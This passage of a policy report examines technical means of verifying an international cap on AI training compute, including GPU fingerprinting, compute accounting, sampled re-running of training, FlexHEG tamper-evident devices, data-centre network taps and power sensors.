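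### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips without a secret number. Processors of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Tee and Happel wrote a program that makes the many processing units inside a chip race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the value each unit reads. The pattern varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

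An owner could record a fixed fingerprint and replay it, so the program also takes a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. The seed determines which parts of the chip join the race and how long each one waits before starting. Before a chip was sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many random seeds. For each later check, the verifier would send one of those seeds, compare the result with the record, and never reuse that seed.

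Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud company. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they registered eight runs and tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the closest match in the register.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95 per cent confidence interval |
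|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8 per cent | 97.3 to 99.5 per cent |
| Better match of two runs | 100 per cent | 98.5 to 100 per cent |

A random guess among 24 chips would be right about 4 per cent of the time, so the program was detecting real differences. In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. But 24 chips is a tiny sample, and a treaty facility might have 10,000. At the single-run error rate, each round of checks would produce about 120 false alarms. The error rate would probably also rise, because a verifier could confuse any of nearly 50 million pairs of chips, compared with 276 pairs among 24 chips. Tee and Happel expect a larger population to require more runs at registration and at each check.

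It would help if the verifier knew which chip should answer, because it could then compare the reply with that chip's record alone. It would then have to decide how much variation to accept from a genuine chip. Nobody yet knows how much the fingerprints change as a chip ages, heats up, loses power or travels by lorry. Tee and Happel list all of these for further work.

The program also takes 2.9 seconds to run, far longer than the signal delays it is supposed to time. The verifier would have to subtract the usual running time from the reply time, so an owner who sped up the program could hide a move, as with any such allowance. For a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur, saving 12.5 milliseconds, or 0.4 per cent of the running time, would be enough to hide a move to Hainan. A limit of 1 km at a treaty site allows only 6.7 microseconds, about two millionths of the running time. Tee and Happel recognise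 that an adversary might overclock the chip or optimise the program, but their experiment tested identification, not timing.

The method's security is also unproven. A state with a chip in its laboratory might learn to simulate the chip's fingerprints on other hardware, and Tee and Happel call for friendly experts to try this repeatedly. They also suggest developing many different programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a cheating state could never be sure it had defeated them all.

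Registering chips would be harder under a treaty than before a sale. Chips already installed in a Chinese data centre would run the program on Chinese servers, and those servers could record every seed and its answer for later use. Inspectors would have to connect each chip to a computer of their own, or remove it.

Fingerprints are therefore a promising supplement to keys but not ready to replace them. Nvidia's keys remain usable as evidence of location for export enforcement if BIS accepts that a well-equipped state laboratory may be able to copy a few. For a treaty, the keys need more hardening as evidence of location than as proof of identity, because an inspector who challenges a chip in person can also see the machine, test it and examine its seals, whereas a landmark server receives only a signature and a time. The parties would need chips whose keys resist extraction in the owner's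 laboratory, or sealed cases that reveal any attempt to reach the keys.

### Firmware as a witness to workloads

Baker and colleagues would go further and have a chip's system software (its firmware and operating system) record what the chip computes and sign the record. Secure boot would stop the owner from removing that software.

Nvidia's current attestation doesn't show what a chip is used for. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an H100 later used to train a forbidden model would have given the same reply as one used to answer customers' questions.

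Confidential Computing was also designed for customers who rent chips in another company's data centre, and it hides their work from that company. In its full confidential mode, the H100 disables the performance counters that developers use to study a program, because they could reveal what the customer is doing. Under a treaty, the customer and the data centre may both answer to the government under inspection, and an outside inspector wants to know about the work. The data centre's operator can also turn confidential mode on or off by resetting the chip.

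In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, a company loading a job would declare whether the job is training or answering queries, and where in the chips' memory the model and data will be. The system software would compare this declaration with the code and data that the chips actually handle, then sign a certificate. The verifier could run its own checks inside Confidential Computing, so that only a short result left the building. Developers have already released a limited open-source version of such certificates.

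Judging whether a declaration is true would be the hardest part. A state could train a forbidden model and disguise the finished model as the output of a weather simulation, so the software would have to examine the work in progress as well as the results. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

The verifier would also need to know that the approved firmware stayed in place between checks, because a state could load it for a check and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot impossible to switch off, but the companies that have tried this left exploitable flaws. Alternatively, a counter inside the chip could record any time the chip ran without approved firmware, and an external electricity meter could help confirm that the chip had run continuously. A state might also mix chips that had the firmware with chips that didn't, and give the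 forbidden work to the latter. The approved chips would have to refuse to work with any chip that could not present a valid certificate.

The slowdown may be tolerable, at least for the confidential part of the scheme. Nvidia advertises 98 per cent of normal performance for Confidential Computing, and in its tests of one large model on Blackwell Ultra chips, output fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent. Those tests measured only how fast the chips answered queries, so the slowdown in training might be larger or smaller. They also did not include the extra work of checking declarations.

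Today's firmware does not carry over to treaty verification as a way to monitor workloads. Secure boot could keep a monitoring program in place once engineers had hardened it and both governments could approve the code, but the program itself would be new. It would also have to run on each maker's chips, so Huawei's engineers would need to build a version that American experts could examine.

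## A cap on training compute and why chip locations cannot verify it

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, and China has declared a data centre outside Beijing with 10,000 H100s. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, and in a real training run it might average 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the data centre can do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

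That is less than a third of the cap, and a run that reached the cap would take about 289 days. The same chips could instead run a chatbot for that time, which the treaty would allow. In both cases they would stay in the same racks, sign with the same keys and reply to a landmark server just as fast.

The problem grows with the number of chips. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in 29 days if used for nothing else. Even if inspectors could account for nine-tenths of the fleet's chip-time, the remaining tenth would be enough to perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP undetected every 90 days, as much as the whole data centre outside Beijing can do. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the number of chips used to develop leading models was already approaching the hundreds of thousands, so 100,000 is a modest figure for a major power.

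Scher and Thiergart study a cap on training compute because the size of a training run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is, and because laws such as the EU's AI Act already use compute thresholds. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a treaty could set its threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, and would have to list which kinds of chip count. A limit on FLOP per second would be easier to inspect because inspectors can count chips, but it would forbid large chatbot services as well as large training runs.

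### Where location data helps

A location check can solve little of this problem, as Baker and colleagues' four claims show. For each claim, the table gives an example of how a state could break the cap.

| What the verifier must establish | How a state could break the cap | What location data adds |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | It declares a chatbot and trains a model | Nothing |
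| The declared work obeyed the rules | It openly declares a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and hopes that nobody adds up the operations | Nothing |
| Declared data centres did no other large-scale work | It trains a second model in chip-time missing from its declarations | The number of chips present, and so the amount of chip-time to explain |
| No large undeclared cluster exists | It moves registered chips to a secret site, or equips the site with chips it never registered | Detects the moved chips but not the unregistered ones |

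A state could also split a violation of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, doing 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in unexplained time at declared sites and another 6 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one, so that only the total exceeds the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, so that each check looks for violations half as large as the one the treaty forbids. The verifier would then have to detect 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in either place.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

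Compute accounting compares the chip-time that was available with the chip-time that the declared work would have used. Location and attendance records help establish how much was available. The 10,000 chips outside Beijing could supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, minus any time they were switched off, which an electricity meter could show.

The second figure is much harder. Suppose China declares one training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the verifier has confirmed that it took place. One of Baker and colleagues' methods converts the run into chip-hours:

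chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

At 40 per cent utilisation, the run accounts for all 21.6 million chip-hours. But training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent, and at that rate the same run needs only 17.3 million, which leaves 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret work. A cautious verifier would therefore assume 50 per cent, and an honest operator that had achieved only 40 per cent would be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-time. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a fifth of the chip-time could be enough to reach the cap in about four months.

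The verifier could help the honest operator tune its software until it reached the assumed rate. This would lower the operator's electricity bill, but it would also give technical help to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator might pay for the help. They add that the best achievable utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent between tasks and machines, so the verifier would need a separate estimate for each kind of work. If the verifier applied an estimate made for training to an honest chatbot service, the service would appear to be hiding other work.

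Instead of assuming a utilisation rate, the verifier could measure the chips' electricity use with meters that both governments had examined, then multiply it by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. However, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ may be legitimate repetition or illicit work, and the meter readings would be much the same. A treaty could limit repetition, but this would make training substantially less efficient. The problem mostly disappears when chips answer queries, because there is then little reason to repeat calculations.

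Energy use per operation also changes with the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An error of that size would be tolerable because 2,000 chips, or 2 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, would need about four years to reach the cap.

A larger ambiguity, which a dishonest operator could exploit, is that the same reading may fit several kinds of work. In Baker and colleagues' simplified example, one server's reading fits either 100 FLOP of task A or 200 FLOP of task B, and another server's reading fits either 200 FLOP of task A or 100 FLOP of task B. The operator does the larger amount on each server but declares the smaller, so half of its computing goes unreported. The remedy is to require that the declared work be divided among the servers roughly as an efficient operator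 would divide it.

The verifier could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A state could also disguise training by slowing it down. Scher and Thiergart think a 20 per cent slowdown might be enough to make it resemble chatbot work, and that a state could tolerate the loss. They would let inspectors read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then watch for departures from that baseline. Baker and colleagues worry that a state might squeeze the declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and say researchers still need to test whether this is possible.

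Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A fleet of 100,000 H100s can reach the cap in 29 days, so the chip-time the verifier cannot account for should need about eight years to reach it. The verifier must therefore account for 99 per cent of chip-time. In a fleet of a million chips, the remaining 1 per cent would reach the cap in 289 days. The unexplained share has to shrink as countries buy more chips, and no published method comes with evidence that it can account for 99 per cent of chip-time when a state is trying to cheat.

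### Re-running samples of the declared work

Accounting works only if the declared work took place. A state could hide a forbidden training run by attributing its chip-time to a permitted run that never happened. Repeating a whole run to check it would take as much computing as the run itself, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only parts of it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that later work builds on. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and each chip in a large run holds some of them in memory. The scheme works like this:

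1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware calculates a hash, a short code that would change if the weights changed, and keeps it where the operator can't alter it.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings, random starting numbers and intermediate versions of the model.
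4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the operator for the transcript that explains each one.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of the training from the transcript and checks that they lead to the recorded weights.

Once the verifier believes the transcript, it can calculate the run's total FLOP, check what data the operator used, and check how the finished model performs in safety tests. Step 1 copies the weights at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each copy.

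A few repetitions can catch a large fabrication. Suppose the operator divides its transcript into 1,000 segments and has invented a tenth of them. If the verifier repeats 30 segments chosen at random, it has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one invented segment. The repetition uses 3 per cent of the original compute. But an operator can join pieces of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would fail, and 30 random repetitions would have a 3 per cent chance of including it. To catch this, the verifier needs a test that takes little compute and that it can run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

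Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested defences against several forgeries in 2023. They had the operator use starting weights and a data order that the verifier could confirm were random, so that nobody could choose them to produce a prepared result. They also checked whether each intermediate version of a model had memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a genuine one should. The test of random starting weights would be especially useful for a cap, because without it a state could split a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two and present the second half as a new model.

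Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful, but note that only limited experiments support them and that new forgeries may appear. One already important weakness is in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The model generates much of its own data during training, so the verifier can't fix a random order for that data in advance. An operator could also hide a forgery in its code, for instance by presenting as training code a program that simply overwrites the weights with prepared ones.

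Compute accounting gives the operator a further reason to exaggerate. The operator could claim to have run the same job several times, or submit a program padded with useless calculations that its chips never performed. Repeating a segment would confirm the result but not expose the padding, because the result would be the same without it. Baker and colleagues would check for duplicate jobs and have software inspect the code for wasted work, and they think the second check would be harder to make reliable.

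Engineers have since worked to make the repetition practical. Chips rarely reproduce a long calculation exactly, because small rounding differences accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers who pay an AI company to adapt or run its model. The company records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of work, and the customer repeats selected blocks inside Confidential Computing hardware, accepting numerical differences within a set tolerance. The blocks are independent, so several machines can check them at once. A treaty verifier could borrow the method, but it would need hardware that both governments trusted and a tolerance narrow enough to stop a state from hiding a forgery.

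*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier hash and timestamp all traffic on the cables entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The records would help to establish that the declared work is genuine and that the cluster did nothing else. They would not show whether the declared work complied with the treaty, and the method does not try to find hidden clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes devices that would issue receipts for the data a chip processed, notes that an operator could do computing elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. Any record of this kind might have the same gap.

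*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty language under which inspectors would continuously monitor total chip use at declared clusters and re-run declared work to check that the declarations were accurate. Export enforcement has nothing equivalent, so compute accounting and re-running are both new components for a treaty. By auditing cloud companies, BIS would at most learn what is in those companies' own records.

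### Who answers for work on rented chips

Many companies train models on rented chips. Suppose a start-up rents 2,000 H100s from each of five cloud companies and runs them together for 289 days. It reaches the cap, but each cloud company has supplied only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the total, and every chip has stayed at its declared address. To notice the violation, the cloud companies or the verifier would have to know that the five tenants were the same firm and add up their use.

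*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that cloud companies vet customers as banks do, checking their identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. It also warns that developers can evade checks on hardware location or shipment by renting data-centre capacity in other countries. BIS faced this problem when Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia, and a treaty would face it if a country with large data centres declined to join.

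The verifier must also decide whom to blame when it finds a violation. The tenant may have deceived the cloud company, the cloud company may have helped, or the government may have ordered both to do it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, and using whether they did so as evidence. Either should notice a violation on its own premises sooner than foreign inspectors do. Suspicion falls on the tenant if the violation is reported, and otherwise on the party that should have reported it.

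The rule is simple and gives companies a reason to watch their customers. However, a government could still let a tenant take the blame once inspectors came close, and a careless company could look complicit. For BIS, attribution usually means finding a person or company to prosecute or cut off from further sales, whereas under a treaty the same finding could decide whether the other side stops complying.

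### Chips that could not have taken part

Scher and Thiergart's chapter on training caps describes a second kind of argument that avoids much of this accounting. The operator can show that some chips could not have joined a large run. There may be too few chips in one place, for example, or in an emergency the operator could unplug them. The chapter's most promising idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data.

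When a model is trained across thousands of chips, groups of chips usually work on different batches of data and must constantly share the resulting adjustments to the weights. Chips that answer text queries need to receive and send only a small amount of text. A treaty could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod and slow connections to everything outside it. A pod working alone at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

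Inspectors could verify the limit with cameras, visits and suitable networking equipment, without reading anyone's code, and the operator would need no new AI chips. The limit also avoids the problem of repeated calculations, because it doesn't matter how efficiently an isolated pod works. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as feasible within a year. The draft agreement on superintelligence also includes such limits. These limits would probably allow a text chatbot but might rule out a video-generation service, which sends far more data.

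### How the target moves

All of these methods become less reliable as researchers learn to train one model across distant data centres with less communication between them. This makes a limit on data exchange easier to evade and lets small sites contribute to large runs. Two clusters of 5,000 H100s could together reach the cap in 289 days. Software that tries to recognise training from outside measurements also becomes less accurate when several providers share the work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

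A treaty that caps the compute of a single training run must also define where the run ends. After the main phase, developers continue with post-training, which may include reinforcement learning. A state could stop the main phase at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use as much again on post-training. Much of the post-training might consist of the model attempting tasks, which uses chips much as serving a chatbot does. If the treaty counted this computing toward the cap, the verifier would have to distinguish it from serving customers. Scher and Thiergart limit their chapter to the main phase and expect much of the danger to come from post-training and the use of finished models.

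The use of a finished model is even harder to control. Shavit points out that anyone who holds the weights of an illegally trained model can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. Proving a year later that a forbidden training run took place would not undo its effects.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement halves every year, then after three years a state could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 1 per cent of chip-time that the verifier could safely ignore in a fleet of 100,000 chips would then be enough to train it in a year. Lowering the cap would bring more companies under inspection and require more precise accounting. Baker and colleagues conclude that no verification system could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see the purpose of verification as overseeing the most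 advanced work long enough for others to prepare defences.

### One stray chip and a fleet of 100,000

A single unlicensed H100 in Shenzhen is an export violation, and an officer who finds it can open a case. Finding the same chip gives a treaty verifier almost no evidence about compliance with the cap, because at 40 per cent utilisation it would take about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. The verifier has to make a claim about the whole fleet, and since nobody can watch every chip, that claim will be statistical.

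Random location checks can support a statement of this kind. As with the return requests that BIS might send, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1 per cent of the fleet has left its declared sites. So if all 300 chips are where they should be, the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent are missing. The number of checks needed to detect a given share of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet. But how quickly missing chips could reach the cap depends on their number, so a larger fleet needs more checks. One per cent of 100,000 chips would take eight years to reach the cap, whereas 1 per cent of two million would take about five months. To rule out 1,000 missing chips among two million, the verifier would need about 6,000 checks.

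Those checks find chips that have moved. For chips that stay in place and do forbidden work, Shavit worked out how many the verifier must inspect if each one records copies of its weights at random. For a run that lasts a year, the number of inspections needed during that year is roughly

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (N / C) × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, N is the number of chips the run needs, C is the number of chips in the fleet, f is the number of copies each chip records per day, and T is the length of each inspection period in days. The last bracket is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one copy during the period. Shavit assumes one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, which makes that chance 95 per cent.

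Shavit also assumes, to be safe, that the state runs its chips at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 3,170 H100s for a year. For a fleet of 100,000 and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the formula gives about 75 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3 (2020), Shavit's figure is about 24,300. Sampling therefore needs few inspections for very large runs but quickly becomes impractical for small ones, which is a good reason to set a cap high.

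With this small number, Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, because a copy made before a run passed the cap would show no violation. To catch a run as it reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to look for runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and inspect about 150 chips a year, some of which would be doing lawful work.

A government could also make several companies contribute a few chips each, so the verifier would have to treat all their chips as one fleet. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

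The scheme would also require firmware that can detect when a chip is training a model, which nobody has built. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish training from work such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, operators would have to exempt some of their chips, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as running the climate model on other kinds of chip or saving intermediate results that the verifier could reproduce.

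### Chips missing from the register

Random sampling works only if the list of chips is complete. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and kept another 8,000 off the list. Inspectors could check all 100,000 and find every one in place and being used as declared, while the other 8,000 did enough computation in a year to reach the cap.

Future chips would be easier to register than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it until it was destroyed. Inspectors would also monitor the few companies that supply critical equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, to detect any secret factory.

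Millions of chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Analysts cited by Baker and colleagues estimated that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Governments could ask owners to declare their chips and compare the totals with sales records, but a small percentage error could hide a large number of chips. If factories had made 5 million chips and the register listed 4.9 million, the missing 100,000 might be scrap, unsold stock and clerical mistakes, or they might be a fleet that could reach the cap in 29 days. Shavit accepts that old chips outside the system limit how small a run it can detect.

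The records that BIS may collect under the Chip Security Act would be a useful start on this list, at least for American chips abroad. A treaty would need stronger records, mainly ones that also cover the chips the Act leaves out, such as those in the United States, those exported before its rules take effect and those made by Huawei. Each government would also want to check the other's factory records for itself.

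If the register has gaps, inspectors must look for the hidden cluster directly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be reliable. There are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, few of which probably hold AI chips, and from a distance an AI chip looks like any other computer. They think a search might work if the clusters of concern held more than 50,000 chips, but the example involves only 8,000. Satellites can detect construction and infrared cameras can detect heat, but neither can show what kind of computer is inside. Baker and colleagues mention that companies have put data centres under water.

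A state could also hide a cluster inside a data centre it has declared. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues would copy nuclear inspectors, who check a building against its plans during construction to make sure it has no secret rooms.

People may be a better source of information about a secret site than satellites, because its builders, suppliers and engineers would all know something about it. A large AI project involves many such people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Baker and colleagues expect such numbers to fall as AI systems take over engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could report a hidden cluster.

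## FlexHEG and other devices designed for rival states to check each other

Electricity readings, re-run training segments and timed replies can support a treaty only if both governments accept the equipment that produces them. Today's AI chips are poorly suited to producing this evidence, because a state may be able to copy their keys and its rival can't examine their firmware. Researchers have therefore designed separate devices that would go beside the chips or on the data centre's cables. Engineers from both sides could take samples of these devices apart to check them.

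The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025. A FlexHEG device has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that reads data about what the AI chip is doing and checks it against an agreed rule. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip and the processor that reveals or resists tampering. The design is flexible because the parties can change the rule without changing the hardware. The processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it.

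### What the guarantee processor can read

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the data that the processor could use:

- the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights during training;
- the instructions that the host computer sends to the chip;
- the traffic between chips;
- performance counters, the chip's own tallies of operations;
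- the chip's power use.

Memory is the most informative source, but the owner might falsify a reading on its way to the processor. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware but reveals much less about the workload. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing several sources, so that a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently.

The preferred FlexHEG design is an "interlock", a guarantee processor on the path data takes into and out of the chip. The verifier would then need little information from Nvidia or Huawei about the chip's internal design. The interlock would also encrypt everything that left the case, so that nobody could read or alter the data on the cables.

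For chips already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own controllers to Nvidia's newest racks, so replacement is practical, at least for a very large customer. But the controller handles only the traffic between servers. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over the fast links to neighbouring chips, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take up about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for the fast links and 0.5 per cent for the network connection.

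A device at the network connection could still read the chip's memory through a feature that Nvidia already supports. But the data would pass through several components that a skilled state might tamper with, and in April 2025 Nvidia's Confidential Computing blocked such access.

### A declared training run, step by step

Suppose the data centre outside Beijing has FlexHEG devices on all 10,000 of its H100s. The operator declares one training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁶. Washington wants to know that the cluster ran only that job and stayed under the cap, and Beijing does not want Washington to see the model. Under Petrie and Aarne's proposals, the check could go like this:

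1. The operator switches the chips off for long enough to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with its FLOP count at zero.
2. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. The processors share encryption keys only among those chips, so no other chip can read the traffic.
3. As the job runs, the operator's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers in memory.
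4. The processor recalculates a random sample of the operations and compares its results with the chip's.
5. The processor adds each operation to its count. Whenever its chip sends data to another chip, it attaches the counts of every chip that contributed to that data.
6. At the end, the processors check the combined record against the rule and sign a short certificate that the cluster ran the declared job and stayed under the cap.

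Only the certificate leaves the building. It doesn't have to give the exact number of FLOP.

Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. They roughly estimate that a chip starts ten operations a second, so a processor that rechecked one operation in 192 would recheck about 4,500 a day. If the operator falsified one operation in a thousand and couldn't predict which ones would be rechecked, the processor would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding a false result within a day.

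Recalculation can't detect an operation that the operator leaves out of its declarations, because there is no false result to find. The processor would have to monitor every instruction that reached the chip or compare the declared work with the chip's running time, and the second method again raises the problem of estimating utilisation.

Step 5 keeps a separate count for every chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its own result back. With a single running total, chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate counts, it reports 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

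Petrie and Aarne propose two defenses against bringing in a half-trained model disguised as training data. An auditor could inspect samples of all incoming data and sign a hash of it, or the device could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some minimum time. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, a state that trained a model in stages would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The wait would also delay an honest company that wanted to train on recent data.

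Much of this still needs research. If each operation took one kilobyte to record, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records each second, so the processors would have to summarise the records as they went. Researchers would also need a standard language for describing operations and ways to check each type. Petrie and Aarne regard this kind of logging as the most valuable research goal in the proposal, but it is also the part an export agency could most easily do without.

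### The enclosure

If the parties only want to verify past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. To rely on a promise about future work, they would need an enclosure that disables the chip as soon as it detects a break-in. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about being discovered could open the enclosure and remove the chip.

One type of case has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a sensor can measure. The device could also derive its signing key from those properties, so that drilling into the case would destroy the key. This resembles Tee and Happel's fingerprinting of chips, but fingerprints the case instead. Another method is to measure how radio waves travel inside the case, although the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes.

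Cooling makes an AI chip harder to protect from tampering than a bank's security module. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall of the case. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool.

Repairs are another difficulty. If each case held a server of eight chips, the data centre outside Beijing would have 1,250 cases. At the replacement rate in the American study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 45 chips would need replacing each year. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates from Meta's training of Llama 3 that an unexpected hardware failure occurs every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 1,750 failures a year, or more than one per case. Restarting a server might fix some of them, but each time technicians opened a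 case to replace a chip, they would expose seven others. The designers could instead put spare chips in each case and leave the broken ones inside.

Some cryptographic devices already have good enclosures. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in 2025 with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and they knew of no public break of any of them. They still thought a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

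That weakness matters less for enforcing a cap on training compute than for keeping models secret. A state would have to open thousands of cases to break the cap, and hide the damage from inspectors who examined a random sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state might need to open just one case to steal a model that a rival had allowed to run only on sealed devices.

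### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the connections between AI chips, which would record the exchanges that a large training run needs. They count FlexHEG as a version of this idea and say the strongest would need redesigned hardware near the chip. Engineers would also need software that could confirm from a whole cluster's traffic that the cluster ran only the declared job.

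Taps at the edge of the data centre are simpler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing traffic in a gateway there. The verifier would pick hashes at random and have a separate, secured cluster check the work behind them. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

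The gateway would also block the ordinary ways of hiding a message in network traffic. It would overwrite any part of a packet that the sender can set freely, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried no information.

The largest remaining leak is through a chatbot's output. A repeated calculation may not match the original exactly, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and the operator can hide data in its choice among acceptable answers. The proposal estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By comparison, faking hardware failures would leak about one kilobit a day.

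Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does so for one of its large models, reportedly with little slowdown. Even with repeatable calculations, the gateway would limit only the data leaving the building. A state could train a secret model inside and get short answers from it over a slow channel, so the verifier would still have to account for the chips' time.

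The gateway would suit existing data centres because it connects to the cables rather than the chips. It needs no breakthrough, but as of mid-2026 it existed only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Devices that rewrite packets at that speed already exist, so the gap looks more like unfinished engineering than a physical limit. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building had no hidden radios or signals on the power lines.

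### Sensors on the power supply

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of watching for departures from a power baseline. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours.

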